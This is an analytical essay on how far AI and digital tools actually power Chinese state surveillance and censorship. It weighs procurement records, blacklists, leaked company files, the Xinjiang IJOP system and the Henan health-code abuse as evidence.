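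Shanghai's prosecutors have since added language models that recommend sentences. A prosecutor who wants probation when the model recommends prison has to explain why and send an approval form to a superior. The prosecutor still decides, but agreeing with the software takes less effort and carries less risk than disagreeing with it. In an office with a heavy caseload, this may make decisions supported by software quite close to automated ones.

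Judges have kept more control, at least formally. China's Supreme People's Court told all courts in 2022 to develop AI systems by 2025 but said AI would never make rulings. In Shenzhen, a system announced in 2024 covers 85 steps of a trial and drafts judgments after the judge confirms the key information. It began with civil and commercial cases, and the court wants to extend it to all types of cases.

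State media counted more than 100 "smart prisons" by August 2023. At Panyu Prison in Guangzhou, a facial recognition roll call flags prisoners who supposedly look angry, and a psychologist then intervenes. Prison authorities in Fujian said in 2025 that they were using DeepSeek to build profiles of inmates and predict their behavior. A facial recognition system can leave prisoners worse off even if it reads faces badly, because staff may act on what it reports.

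### Machines delete, people judge

Censorship is more automated than most other kinds of control. In September 2025 microphones caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) retells an account of a WeChat user who then joked to a colleague about immortality. The message vanished from the user's phone and never reached the colleague. Another user tried the same phrase, with the same result. No official would have had time to read such messages one by one.

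Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI now does much of online censorship, scanning huge volumes of material and deleting banned content within seconds. Companies such as Tencent and Baidu also sell censorship software to smaller firms, which have to police their own users. In Baidu's product, AI first sorts posts by risk, and human reviewers handle satire, coded language and other cases where context matters. Their decisions are then used to train the models.

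More than 100 job advertisements, many of them from 2025, show why companies still hire these reviewers. Employers asked for "political acumen" and an eye for online trends, and some wanted people who could read Uyghur or Tibetan. Automation is difficult partly because people living under repression learn to disguise what they mean, which leaves less useful material for training the software. The jobs pay poorly, most often 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), and frequently include giving feedback to improve the automated system.

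Measured by the number of posts handled, machines do most of the censorship, but people still decide many of the politically difficult cases and train the software to recognize what is off limits. Law writes that it is unclear whether AI has made censorship much cheaper overall.

### Why outsiders see too much automation

Sales material is one reason outsiders may overestimate how much of the work machines do. A vendor that admits its product needs constant human correction will lose contracts to a vendor that doesn't admit it, and an official who has spent public money on the product has little reason to correct the vendor's claims. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that vendors of surveillance software may play down their systems' uncertainty and so hide how much human judgement is still necessary. Foreign researchers then find the same claims in a company announcement, a government post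 and a newspaper, and may count them as three separate pieces of evidence even though they all come from the vendor.

Demonstrations also mislead, because police and reporters naturally choose cases where everything worked. In 2020 a police newspaper reported that Hangzhou's system had recognised a fugitive on the street and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes. This may well be true, but we can't infer from one arrest how many fugitives the cameras missed or how many innocent people the police stopped. The Dangyang drone example has the same problem.

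The state also benefits when people overestimate its surveillance. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate at any time. The inmates behave because they might be watched. Similarly, citizens who believe that AI monitors everything will censor themselves even where the state isn't watching. But rulers may then mistake fearful silence for support. The bluff can also collapse once people see the system fail or see an official abuse it, as happened with the health codes in Henan.

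The argument is plausible, but Anastasopoulos and Lian do not measure how much obedience comes from the bluff and how much from real monitoring. People who received a home visit after the 2022 protests had good reason to fear the system. Still, foreign accounts that describe Chinese surveillance as all-seeing may make the bluff more convincing, even when the writers intend to condemn the surveillance.

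Old errors about social credit also appear in careful work. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) argues that China's control rests partly on a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations, and that AI has not given the state total control. Yet it lists a social credit system that "tracks behaviour across domains" among China's high-tech tools.

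### Why the low-tech findings may be out of date

The evidence that social credit was low-tech dates mainly from 2018 to 2021, and Pei's estimates of informants mostly concern the 2010s. These findings were well founded, but they predate cheap and capable language models. Much of what kept the system low-tech was that people had to read reports, copy records from one format into another and check for mistakes, which is the kind of clerical work these models do well.

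CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated Xiamen's list of more than 100 possible uses of AI in city offices. Most involve finding patterns and errors in large amounts of data, including omissions in paperwork. These are proposals, but similar tools are already in use elsewhere. In April 2025, Anhui province launched a system for prosecutors that reportedly cuts case review time by 50 to 70 per cent.

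The largest change could come in checking alerts. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that human checks slow a surveillance system because alerts arrive faster than analysts can review them. If a language model did the first round of checking, the same number of officers could handle far more alerts, and the authorities might watch well over 1 per cent of the population. The model would make mistakes, but a police force that doesn't mind questioning innocent people could tolerate many such errors.

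Better software does less to remove the other limits. Agencies that benefit from withholding their data will still withhold it, and the Party has its own reasons to spread surveillance among rival organisations. Someone still has to visit the people on the watch lists. Weber expects robots to take over some of that work, but he says they were not yet doing it in 2025.

Changes in staffing would be one of the better signs that machines had taken over the work. If Chinese platforms stopped advertising for censors while posts kept disappearing as fast as before, software would probably be making the judgements that people make now. Fewer grid attendants would be a less certain sign, since a county might have run out of money to pay them.

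## Which evidence shows what a closed system does?

The job advertisements for censors are good evidence because companies wrote them to recruit staff, not to impress customers or foreign researchers. Much of what outsiders know about Chinese surveillance comes from documents like these, written for some purpose other than informing them. Police post procurement notices to attract bids, courts publish blacklists to shame debtors, and companies keep minutes so that staff remember what they agreed. What we can learn from such a document depends on its purpose and on how far the system had progressed from plan to effect.

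| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement notices | An agency wanted a system and, if there is an award, bought it | Whether anyone installed, connected or used it |
| Published administrative records | Officials are using a list or a penalty | What officials do on systems the public can't see |
| Police handbooks | What police want their systems to do | Whether a particular police force has such a system |
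| Exposed databases | Data from several sources have reached one system | Whether police work with that system |
| Leaked company files | What a firm sold, planned and struggled with | Whether the plans worked, and what happened after the last file |
| Interviews and fieldwork | What happened to particular people | Which technology, if any, caused it, and how common it is |

### What agencies set out to buy

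ChinaFile studied surveillance purchases using notices from the Chinese government's procurement website. Its researchers, Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg, kept a notice only if it contained a surveillance term, such as "facial recognition camera", and came from a body involved in monitoring people, such as a police bureau or a petitions office. That gave them 76,375 notices from June 2004 to May 2020. Only 22,061 of these announced that a company had won a contract. Some of the others were earlier notices about the same purchases, so treating 76,375 as the number of purchases would count some of them two or three times.

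About 7,000 of the notices came with supplementary documents, and a few hundred explained at length why officials wanted the equipment. In Xiqiao, a town of roughly 300,000 people in Guangdong province, officials planned 300 facial recognition cameras around the "four basic needs" of food, clothing, housing and transport, which meant filming people at grocery stores and bus stations. In 2017, police in one Harbin district wanted software to trace a person's train tickets, hotel stays and bank transactions. They also wanted a module that would learn from old case files to predict who might turn to terrorism.

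Officials in two counties of Gansu province asked for a system that sounds much like the citizen score. According to ChinaFile, it would calculate a daily point score for every person its cameras captured, based on behaviour such as entering a "high-risk zone". We can conclude only that the two counties asked for this. They used identical language, so we can't be sure that both had thought of it. Private agents run the bidding for local governments and put together many of the supplementary documents, so the matching text may come from one agent's or vendor's template.

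Batke and Ohlberg said the equipment's effectiveness was uncertain and its coordination partial at best, with more than 8,500 state and Party agencies among the buyers. But Samantha Hoffman of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute warned them against seeing only chaos. She said the projects run for many years or even decades, and that a lot of standardisation is under way within them.

Reading more procurement notices doesn't show whether the equipment worked. Qian, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Four Takeaways From a Times Investigation Into China's Expanding Surveillance State*, reviewed more than 100,000 bidding documents for the *New York Times* and found that officials wanted far more personal data than outsiders had known. This is good confirmation of what officials wanted. But the reporters were in much the same position as ChinaFile when it came to judging the equipment's performance,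 and they called the new technologies "largely unproven" in their article as reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

### What officials publish about people

We can learn more from blacklists, because a name on one means that some official has used it. The most systematic study of these records discussed here is *Clear Sanctions, Vague Rewards* (2019), by Severin Engelmann, Mo Chen and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich. They collected 194,829 records from Beijing's official social credit website and 942 reports about well-behaved and badly behaved people from the national one. Most explanations of blacklisting set out what someone had done and what penalty followed, but the accounts of good behaviour were much vaguer about how to earn a reward.

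*Blacklists and Redlists in the Chinese Social Credit System* (2021) opens by saying that social credit was expected to become a nationwide scoring system. In the second half of 2019, Engelmann, Chen and colleagues examined the websites of 30 of China's 31 provincial-level governments. They found 273 blacklists and 154 redlists, which praise people and firms for good conduct, but no social credit scores. Five sites counted how many records a person or firm had, but none ranked people, and there was little sign of AI. The only list that all 30 had in common was the one for people who defy court judgments.

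The team looked again in February and March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. Fifteen provincial-level governments had already published blacklists for offences such as selling fake health products or breaking quarantine. Officials could evidently extend the lists to new kinds of conduct within weeks, which is hard to learn from a planning document.

The records are less useful for finding out what happened to people afterwards. Of the 28 governments that had published entries on their lists of judgment debtors, only 12 indicated whether the debtor had since complied, and only six gave a date for removing the entry. The design of the websites can also mislead. Guangxi let visitors page through all its blacklist records, ten at a time, over 6,852 pages. Shanghai showed ten records, and visitors had to search for a particular name to see any others. A researcher who counted visible records would have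 concluded that Guangxi was far harsher than Shanghai.

A public website also doesn't show what the police keep on their own network. The Munich team's findings are strong evidence against a published score, and fairly strong evidence against any score meant to work by shaming people. They reveal little about whether there is a risk rating that only police officers see.

### A handbook and an unlocked database

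For policing, we have to rely on more unusual sources, such as a 277-page handbook on "smart policing" that came out of Tsinghua University in 2018. Few foreigners had paid attention to it, though it was never secret. *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025) summarises it in English. NetAskari is the pseudonym of a cybersecurity researcher who used to work as a journalist in China.

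Much of the handbook concerns data formats and storage, because police had collected more data than they could search. It describes how to combine several identifiers into one code per person, so that officers can look up even people without a national identity card. Screenshots from an application for the police in Hunan province show how an officer can follow people's hotel check-ins, train journeys and flights, see who they call, and check how many "ex-convicts", "drug addicts" and "ethnic minorities" live in an area.

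The screenshots are the best evidence in the book, because someone must at least have built the interface. They don't show how many officers had access to it or how complete the data were. NetAskari infers from them that an officer needs no court order, just a login and the right permissions. That may be true, but screenshots can't establish what police rules require. He assumes that current systems are far more capable than the ones in the book. He is probably right, given how much else has changed since 2018, but the book doesn't show it. He also reports that many regional officers had not learned to enter data properly, which is an important weakness.

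NetAskari later found a working example of such software. He opened an unsecured web dashboard, expecting made-up test data. According to Zheng (2026), in *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, he found files on almost every foreign journalist based in Beijing around 2021, including himself, with passport photos, mobile numbers and visa details. A developer had made the platform to help police track foreigners in Zhangjiakou, the city near Beijing that co-hosted the 2022 Winter Olympics. It recorded the carriage and seat of people arriving by train and collected photographs from the facial recognition gates at local ski resorts.

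The dashboard was apparently a demonstration version, but it held real people's data, which those people could check. Sophia Yan, a former China correspondent of the *Telegraph*, found her passport number, phone number and workplace in it, as well as a label marking her as "trackable" and 78 sightings at a single junction, according to the monthly digital rights report of the human rights group HRIC (2026). NetAskari recognised the movements of acquaintances who had recently gone skiing. Nobody can test a procurement notice in this way. The dashboard is strong evidence that data from the visa authorities, the railways and private ski resorts had reached one system at least once.

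Zheng goes much further, writing that the authorities can "perfectly anticipate" a journalist's itinerary and that shaking off a police tail is now obsolete. A demonstration can't establish either claim. We don't know whether the Zhangjiakou police ever used the finished product, how often it confused one foreigner with another, or whether officers acted on its alerts.

Sometimes we can't tell who owns a database. NetAskari gave TechCrunch a sample from another unsecured database, on a server belonging to the Chinese technology company Baidu. It held material for a language model that would detect dissent, with entries as recent as December 2024. TechCrunch found no indication of who had built the database, and Baidu's hosting doesn't show that Baidu was involved, because many kinds of organisations rent its servers. Somebody was working on such a model, but we can't say whether it was a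 ministry, a contractor hoping for a sale or a research group.

### What company files can and can't settle

Readers of leaked company files need to ask who leaked them, even though such files seem like the best evidence because the staff who wrote them didn't expect outsiders to read them. When files from a Chinese company that monitored foreign social media appeared online in February 2024, an accompanying note suggested that the leaker was a disgruntled employee, but Michigan Public (2024) pointed out that the leak could also have come from a competitor or an intelligence operation. Official denials don't help much in deciding whether to trust a leak. The Chinese government called the China Cables, leaked documents about the camps in Xinjiang, "pure fabrication and fake news", according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ).

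Genuine files can contain exaggerations too. In 2025, documents leaked from two Chinese companies, GoLaxy and Geedge Networks. Security writer Bruce Schneier's *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies* (2025) quotes reporting that such firms are driven as much by financial targets and competitive bids as by ideology. The files may therefore contain some of their sales talk.

GoLaxy profiles people using social media data, then uses AI personas to influence them. Vanderbilt University researchers studied nearly 400 pages of its documents. According to the university's *AI propaganda has arrived, Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025), the company "apparently deployed" campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Defense One (2025) reported that a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy. It also reported that the documents indicate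 work with senior intelligence, Party and military bodies, but that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control. Even a document proving that a campaign ran wouldn't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

### The Geedge files

Geedge sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, China's system for censoring and monitoring the internet. Roughly 100,000 of its internal documents surfaced in 2025, according to OODA Loop's *China Explores AI to Predict Potential Dissenters, Leaked Documents Show*. Benson and Goldstein (2026) analysed them at Vanderbilt in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*. Some of their findings concern systems that were well past the planning stage, which Geedge had already exported to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan.

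The more alarming material comes from the minutes and progress reports of Geedge's research teams. The teams were exploring how large language models could make sense of intercepted data about where people went, whom they knew and what they did online. They aimed to profile people deemed "harmful" and anticipate what those people might do next, and with whom. Tibetan Review's *Chinese company developing AI-powered technology to predict potential dissidents* (2026), a summary of *New York Times* reporting, describes a meeting on 5 February 2024 in which researchers discussed profiling people to "identify their intent".

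In the 2024 files, the researchers discuss "GPU limitations", a shortage of the chips that train and run AI models. After that, Benson and Goldstein see a shift towards knowledge graphs, an older method that stores people, places and things in a database along with the links between them. The team also looked for ways to get more out of its Nvidia A800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules.

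The files are evidence of research on the predictive system and of a problem with that research. Benson and Goldstein don't report a finished product, a customer for it or anyone the police questioned because of it. They write that the current capabilities of such systems "remain unclear" and that the predictions may be less accurate than the designers hope. The files stop in 2024, and Geedge may have made a lot of progress since or dropped the idea.

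Benson and Goldstein are less careful elsewhere in the paper, where they write of a "comprehensive monitoring architecture" that combines internet traffic, location data and social connections into a single profile for each citizen. A reader could easily take that for a working system covering 1.4 billion people. But "architecture" can also mean a design, and the passages on the research teams describe people who were still working out what to build.

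The news coverage was less careful still. The *New York Times* broke the story under a fairly restrained headline, *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk* (Barnes, 2026), and its summary line said the company had "struggled to develop" the technology. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, said Geedge was "on the verge" of making the plot of a Captain America film come true. LatestLY ran the headline *China's 'Hydra-Style' AI Surveillance System Could Predict Future Government Critics*, a reference to the villains of the same film. Within a few headlines, the coverage was describing a research team's ambition as a system's capability, much as the 2014 outline had come to be described as a citizen score.

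These articles add no evidence, because they all rely on the *New York Times* and the Vanderbilt researchers. Retelling can also lose information. Tibetan Review and NDTV credit the same quotation to different people, one to Goldstein and the other to Benson.

Benson and Goldstein also have a stake in how the leak is read, because they openly argue for stricter American export controls on AI chips. Their case needs the surveillance to be dangerous and a shortage of chips to be holding it back, and they find support in the files for both. Their evidence is weakest on what caused the shortage. By their own account, the United States tightened its rules in October 2023 just as Chinese demand for chips was surging, and either could have left a company like Geedge short. Geedge may also have chosen knowledge graphs partly because they were cheaper. The timing fits their explanation, but their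 claim that export controls were "quietly suffocating Beijing's surveillance ambitions" generalizes from one company's research notes to a whole country.

American officials thought Geedge had enough chips for its existing products and would probably struggle only with the most ambitious version of its predictive technology, according to Tibetan Review. If they are right, the controls did little to limit the tools Geedge was already selling. Benson and Goldstein may still have read the files correctly, and other researchers who read Chinese can check their interpretation because the files are public.

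### What people can report

Only people who live under these systems can tell us what it is like. The *New York Times* interviewed Zhang Yuqiao, a 74-year-old who has petitioned the government for most of his adult life and wants compensation for the torture of his parents during the Cultural Revolution. He used to get to Beijing by avoiding the main highways. Now he turns off his phones, pays in cash and buys several train tickets to places he isn't going. Surveillance has clearly changed his behaviour, but he can't tell us which of these precautions are necessary because he doesn't know how the police would find him.

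The same problem comes up even when the police catch someone. In February 2020 they detained the civil rights lawyer Xu Zhiyong, who had been in hiding for nearly two months without using a mobile phone. He sometimes went out to eat and exercise, so a camera may have recognised him, or someone may have informed on him. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told ChinaFile that finding definitive evidence of the technology's role in such a case was "like trying to find a needle in the sea". NetAskari, who has reported from sensitive regions, writes that police sometimes met him on arrival. They could have learned of his trips from ticket records or a talkative contact.

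Fear makes testimony harder to interpret. Darren Byler, who studies surveillance of the Uyghurs, told ChinaFile that rumours in Xinjiang make people think the system works better than it does. If a researcher interviews twenty people who have all heard the same rumour, their agreement is weak evidence of how well the technology works.

Surveys reach more people but are hardly easier to interpret. The political scientist Genia Kostka asked about 2,200 Chinese citizens online about social credit, and around 80 per cent viewed it positively. Engelmann and colleagues question how far we can trust such answers when people know the state watches the internet. Some respondents surely meant what they said, especially if they saw the blacklists as a way to catch swindlers, but a survey can't distinguish them from people who thought it safer to approve.

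Visits are often better for finding out whether anybody uses a system. The journalists who went to Rongcheng in 2024 could see that residents had stopped caring about points, which they could not have learned from any regulation. But a visitor sees one place at one time, and usually only what officials are willing to show.

### When the records go missing

If researchers find no trace of a system, it may not exist, or someone may have removed the traces. Only 176 of the procurement notices in ChinaFile's collection, about 0.2 per cent, come from Xinjiang, which has nearly 2 per cent of China's population. Xinjiang was the most heavily watched region in China, and its authorities were expanding surveillance at an extraordinary rate during those years. Batke and Ohlberg think officials probably deleted notices after journalists wrote about them. The number of notices greatly understates how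 much surveillance equipment the region bought.

The Munich researchers had trouble accessing records that were supposed to be public. In 2019 they tested the provincial social credit websites from 44 servers around the world and found access from abroad unstable, so they used servers inside China. Even then, they needed six months to document all the sites they could reach. Chongqing's site never responded. Some sites blocked automated collection and suspended the researchers' internet addresses, in a few cases permanently. When the researchers tried again in early 2020, they could reach only 25 of the 31 sites, and Beijing's was one of those they couldn't reach. Their count of 15 governments with pandemic blacklists is therefore a minimum.

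It is hard to say how much of this was deliberate, since a blocked website and a badly run one can look the same from Munich. Gaps can also have innocent causes, such as the pandemic, which probably contributed to the drop in procurement notices of every kind in late 2019 and early 2020.

HRIC reported in May 2026 that founders, researchers and executives at private Chinese AI companies now need official permission to travel abroad. Foreign researchers may therefore have fewer chances to talk to the people who know best what the software can do.

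But China still publishes some procurement records. The *New York Times* collected more than 100,000 bidding documents for its 2022 investigation, and in 2026 the Changning police in Shanghai were still publishing tenders detailed enough to specify the number of video streams. If an office regularly publishes its purchases and there is no notice for a predictive policing system, it probably hasn't bought one on the open market, but the lack of a notice from a county in Xinjiang is almost no evidence of that.

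### Putting the pieces together

Two pieces of evidence strengthen each other only if one could be wrong without the other being wrong too. This is easy to overlook with Chinese surveillance, because so few people investigate it. The English summary of the handbook, the Zhangjiakou dashboard and the database for detecting dissent all reached the public through NetAskari, a pseudonymous researcher. He seems careful, and anyone can read the handbook itself, but someone who relied on all three would be relying heavily on him.

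The evidence is independent enough to be convincing on one claim, that some Chinese police forces can combine a person's travel records with other data about them. The Harbin police asked for this in a procurement notice in 2017. The Tsinghua handbook shows it on screens from Hunan a year later. The Zhangjiakou dashboard contained real examples, and Yan found her own records among them. Zheng also mentions that in 2025 police in Shanghai's Putuo district awarded a $200,000 contract for a "Holistic Personnel Archive System". These documents come from different places and kinds of authors, and it is hard to think of a single error or exaggeration that would explain them all.

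The evidence that police can predict who will become a dissident is much weaker. It consists of the Harbin police's wish for a prediction module, Geedge's research notes, and a database whose owner is unknown. Because these sources are separate, together they make it more certain that Chinese police and companies want this technology. But they all come from the early stages, and more documents like them would not show whether it works. We would need case files in which officers acted on a prediction, or test results showing how many people the software wrongly flagged. Researchers have come closest to this in Xinjiang, where they could reverse-engineer the police's IJOP app and search a leaked database from the company Landasoft.

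## When does correcting an exaggeration lead to complacency?

It was right to correct the exaggerated accounts of social credit, but what researchers found in Xinjiang is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that fears of Chinese digital control were mostly hype. The correction can easily lead readers to four false conclusions: that there was no real control because there was no single score, that a fragmented system is harmless, that nobody suffers if most people are unaffected, and that a state whose systems were low-tech a few years ago must still have low-tech systems. The IJOP and the health code show why each is wrong.

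### No single score, so no control

Xinjiang, in China's far north-west, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. From late 2016 the authorities sent up to a million of them to camps for political indoctrination, and used the IJOP to help choose whom to send.

The most detailed account of the system is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The group obtained a copy of the IJOP's phone app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer it. The researchers had no password and never connected to the police servers, so they saw no real person's file. They read the source code and rebuilt as many of the app's screens as they could, and someone who knew the app recognised the results. This is a good way to learn what officers had to collect and what set off an alert, at least in the version of November 2017, but it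 can't show how the central system behind the app chose its targets or how often it was wrong.

Officers used the app to record details such as a person's height to the centimetre, blood type, bank account and religious status. The system linked all this to the national identity number and added data collected automatically. Petrol stations recorded who was filling up which car, and the app's alerts about electricity use included meter readings. Some checkpoints had "data doors" that collected identifying codes from people's phones without their knowledge.

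Most of the behaviour that raised an alert was legal. The app listed 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp, and 36 types of person for special attention. People could also trigger an alert by staying abroad too long, using someone else's phone or having a relative who had just got a new number. An officer received the alert as a task on their phone. If a household had used an unusual amount of electricity, the officer went to ask why, picked an explanation from a menu, such as new appliances or renovation work, and decided whether the police should investigate further. When the system flagged someone at a checkpoint, the officer could be told to do anything from collecting more information to arresting the person immediately.

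As far as Human Rights Watch could tell, much of this ran on simple rules, such as investigating a driver who is not the car's registered owner. These rules need a lot of data but hardly any AI.

They could still control where people went. A man the researchers call Alim moved around freely for a week after the police released him from detention. Then an orange alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and officers took him to a police station. The officers told him the list changed every day and advised him to stay away from public places. He had no score to look up, and nobody had warned him he was on a list.

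### The score that did exist

Officials in Xinjiang did give people scores. Kang (2025), in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, an investigation for the Associated Press (AP), drew on files from Landasoft, a Shanghai company that used to sell IBM's police software and later sold the Xinjiang police its own imitation. The files, which included more than 20,000 company emails and a large database, came from an intermediary who feared retribution and declined to be identified, according to AP's description of its sources in The Independent. Kang also had accounts from 16 former police officers, officials and engineers from Xinjiang, so the investigation depends less on the leak.

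The software compiled a file on each person and attached tags such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad". Administrators then questioned people, scored their risk and decided whom to detain. They classed people as high, medium or low risk, often using a 100-point scale with deductions for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55 years old, or just being Uyghur.

In some ways this was closer to the popular picture than anything in social credit. Officials scored people partly on everyday behaviour and could lock up those who scored badly. But the imagined citizen score was supposed to make people behave, which required them to know the rules and be able to improve their score. A 30-year-old Uyghur could do nothing about the deductions for age and ethnicity. The score helped officials sort people but gave those people no way to earn better treatment.

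Officials in Xinjiang were scoring members of one targeted population while commentators abroad worried about a score for 1.4 billion people that did not exist. The surveillance in Xinjiang was already partly public, since Human Rights Watch had first reported on the IJOP in February 2018, eight months before Mike Pence's speech about the "Social Credit Score".

The two investigations name different suppliers for the IJOP. Human Rights Watch traced it to a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned military contractor, while Kang writes that Landasoft's software powered it. Both may be right, because a system this large could easily have had several suppliers. But we can't be sure whether the 100-point scores were part of the IJOP or whether administrators calculated them separately.

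The evidence is better on what happened after the system flagged someone. The Irish Times' *China Cables* describes a leaked bulletin of 25 June 2017, one of several documents the Chinese government calls fabricated. According to the bulletin, the system had flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in the preceding six days. After checking the names, officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" centres and criminally detained another 706. About two thirds of those flagged had therefore lost their freedom by the time of the bulletin.

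The Xinjiang government told AP that it uses surveillance against terrorism and crime and does not target any particular ethnicity. That claim is hard to reconcile with a scale that deducts points for being Uyghur. Human Rights Watch also analysed a list of detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang. Its analysis, which IFEX republished, strongly suggests that the vast majority of the people whom the IJOP flagged were detained for lawful, non-violent behaviour.

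### What people still had to do

All this took an enormous amount of human work. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials from government agencies, state companies and public institutions to visit households regularly. They also recruited nearly 100,000 police officers to go door to door collecting names, fingerprints and face scans. One official complained that colleagues had worked so hard to keep up with the IJOP's requirements that their eyes were red. The app also scored the officials on how well they completed their tasks.

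In 2017 local officials put Kalbinur Sidik, a teacher, in charge of collecting information on her neighbours. She told Kang she had watched a young official click a button marked "Push Alert", which filled the screen with the names of people to detain and interrogate. Sidik and five other former officers and administrators said that Xinjiang also had arrest quotas. Police with a quota would have had to arrest people even if the software had flagged no one, so it is difficult to say how many detentions the software caused.

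The software was not very good either. Landasoft's engineers once had to rush to fix a bug so that the authorities could release hundreds of people in the high-risk category. A former police officer who checked identity cards found that cameras often mistook one person for another. Yet superiors told officers that "computers cannot lie", and many officers were too afraid to question the lists. Crude software was good enough for the authorities because, according to Nureli Abliz, an engineer who worked for the Xinjiang government, they preferred seizing thousands of innocent people to letting one criminal escape.

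### Most people are unaffected, so nobody is

A million people detained in Xinjiang's camps would be less than 0.1 per cent of China's population but about one in 13 of the region's Turkic Muslims. Researchers could survey thousands of people across the country without meeting anyone who had been in a camp. Similarly, most people will never be blacklisted, but that is little reassurance to people the state has singled out for other reasons.

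Some of these people live far from Xinjiang. Kang describes the Yangs, a farming family in the eastern province of Jiangsu who have spent 16 years contesting the seizure of their land. More than a dozen cameras surround their house. They have tried to travel to Beijing 20 times in the past few years to petition the government, and each time masked men have seized them, often before they could set off. According to criminal charges that the father, Yang Guoliang, received in 2025, stopping the family's petitions cost the police about $37,000. Kang writes that tens of thousands of people across China live under comparable restrictions.

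The state lacks the resources to treat everyone the way it treats dissidents, but it doesn't need to. Brussee argues against the idea of a citizen score by asking why Beijing would build an all-encompassing system for a mostly well-behaved population when it already has what he considers far more efficient covert tools for suppressing particular groups of dissidents. If he is right, we can't tell from a low share of people affected whether the repression is weak or just well aimed.

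It can also reach people whom nobody has flagged. The police who follow Yang Guoliang have frightened his relatives into cutting contact with him.

### Fragmented, so harmless

The health code was about as fragmented as social credit. It began in Hangzhou, where the city government and Alibaba built the first version in four days and launched it on 11 February 2020, according to *Decoding China's COVID-19 Health Code Apps* (Zhang, 2022). Nine days later, more than 100 cities had adopted the version made by Alipay, Alibaba's payment affiliate (TechNode, 2020). All 31 provincial-level governments adopted codes within 39 days. The codes did not share one central system. Local governments decided whether to have an app and what kind, although in March the State Council introduced a platform that let the codes recognise one another (Fortune, 2020).

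Yu (2022), in *Living in the era of codes*, counts 33 or 34 separate health code systems and compares them with the patchwork of social credit. The health code systems had gaps. Yu retells a story that circulated on WeChat in 2021, in which a plane to Tibet had to land in Chengdu, then a high-risk area, and the captain told the passengers to leave their phones off. Their codes stayed green.

For most people, though, the code was unavoidable. It had more than 900 million users by December 2021, and people needed a green code to enter a shop or get on a bus. Old people without smartphones had particular trouble. In one case that spread online, an old man had to leave a bus after paying the fare because he had no code to show the driver.

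Local officials could also use the code against people who weren't ill. In April 2022 four rural banks in Henan province stopped their customers from withdrawing their savings, worth as much as $1.5 billion by one estimate cited by Hong Kong Free Press (2022). Hundreds of depositors from across China planned to travel to Henan in June to protest. Several told Reuters that the authorities had turned their codes red (Tham, 2022, *China bank protest stopped by health codes turning red, depositors say*). Chang and Luo (2022) reported similar accusations in *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app*.

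The affair came out because the depositors could see the red codes on their phones and complained on social media and to reporters. The Henan authorities first suggested that a database glitch might be to blame. But anger online grew, and the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, opened an investigation.

On 22 June, Zhengzhou's discipline commission announced that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, according to Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code* (2022). Only 446 had scanned a code in the city. The other 871 were elsewhere and had scanned a Zhengzhou code that someone had sent them. Feng Xianbin, who ran the "social control" department of the city's epidemic headquarters, made the decision with his deputy, without authorisation. A stability maintenance official, a health code official and a manager at a local data company carried it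 out.

All five received administrative sanctions. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* reports that Feng lost his Party position and his job and that his deputy was demoted, although Global Times mentions only a warning for her. A lawyer in Shanghai pointed out that these were internal Party punishments. Two days later a National Health Commission official insisted that the codes were only for controlling the epidemic (Zhang, 2022, *Authorities adamant that health codes must be used for COVID prevention only*). Sixth Tone found that depositors were still getting red codes in July. Even so, thousands of people protested outside the central bank's branch in Zhengzhou on 10 July, and PTS's *Chinese Bank Depositors Face Police in Angry Protest* mentions reports that unidentified people beat some of them.

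Fragmentation did little to protect the depositors and may have made the abuse easier. Two city officials could turn the codes red without asking Beijing. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe the code in this episode as "a switch that could be flipped for political convenience". The effects also apparently spread from one local system to another. A woman in Qingdao told Sixth Tone that her Zhengzhou code had turned red on 11 June and her Qingdao code a week later, though she had not left home or met anyone likely to be infected.

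This probably happened to more people than the 1,317 depositors. Hong Kong Free Press reported that some dissidents had said in the preceding months that their codes turned red too. In the Henan case, by contrast, many people had the same grievance and could compare their experiences.

### How a scattered system avoids blame

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, a study from June, examine fragmentation in other countries as well. They compare six systems:

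- the IJOP in Xinjiang
- Sfera, which lets passengers on the Moscow metro pay by facial recognition
- Lavender, which the Israeli military used to identify targets in Gaza
- the vans from which British police run live facial recognition
- SlimmeCheck, a model for detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam
- Flock Safety's network of licence plate cameras in the United States

They follow each system through ten stages: the original idea, the public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, launch, oversight, safeguards and current state.

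The IJOP and Sfera were the most centralised, and few people outside the executive had any power to stop them. Flock's network was the most fragmented. Sania and colleagues found that businesses, homeowners' associations and private citizens own the data from their cameras and share some of it with the police informally. Federal agencies can use such arrangements to get around state laws. Police have to record a reason for each search, but the reasons are often too vague for an audit to be useful, and the company can't detect when a user abuses the system. It is also unclear whether the company, the police or the camera's owner should answer for any abuse.

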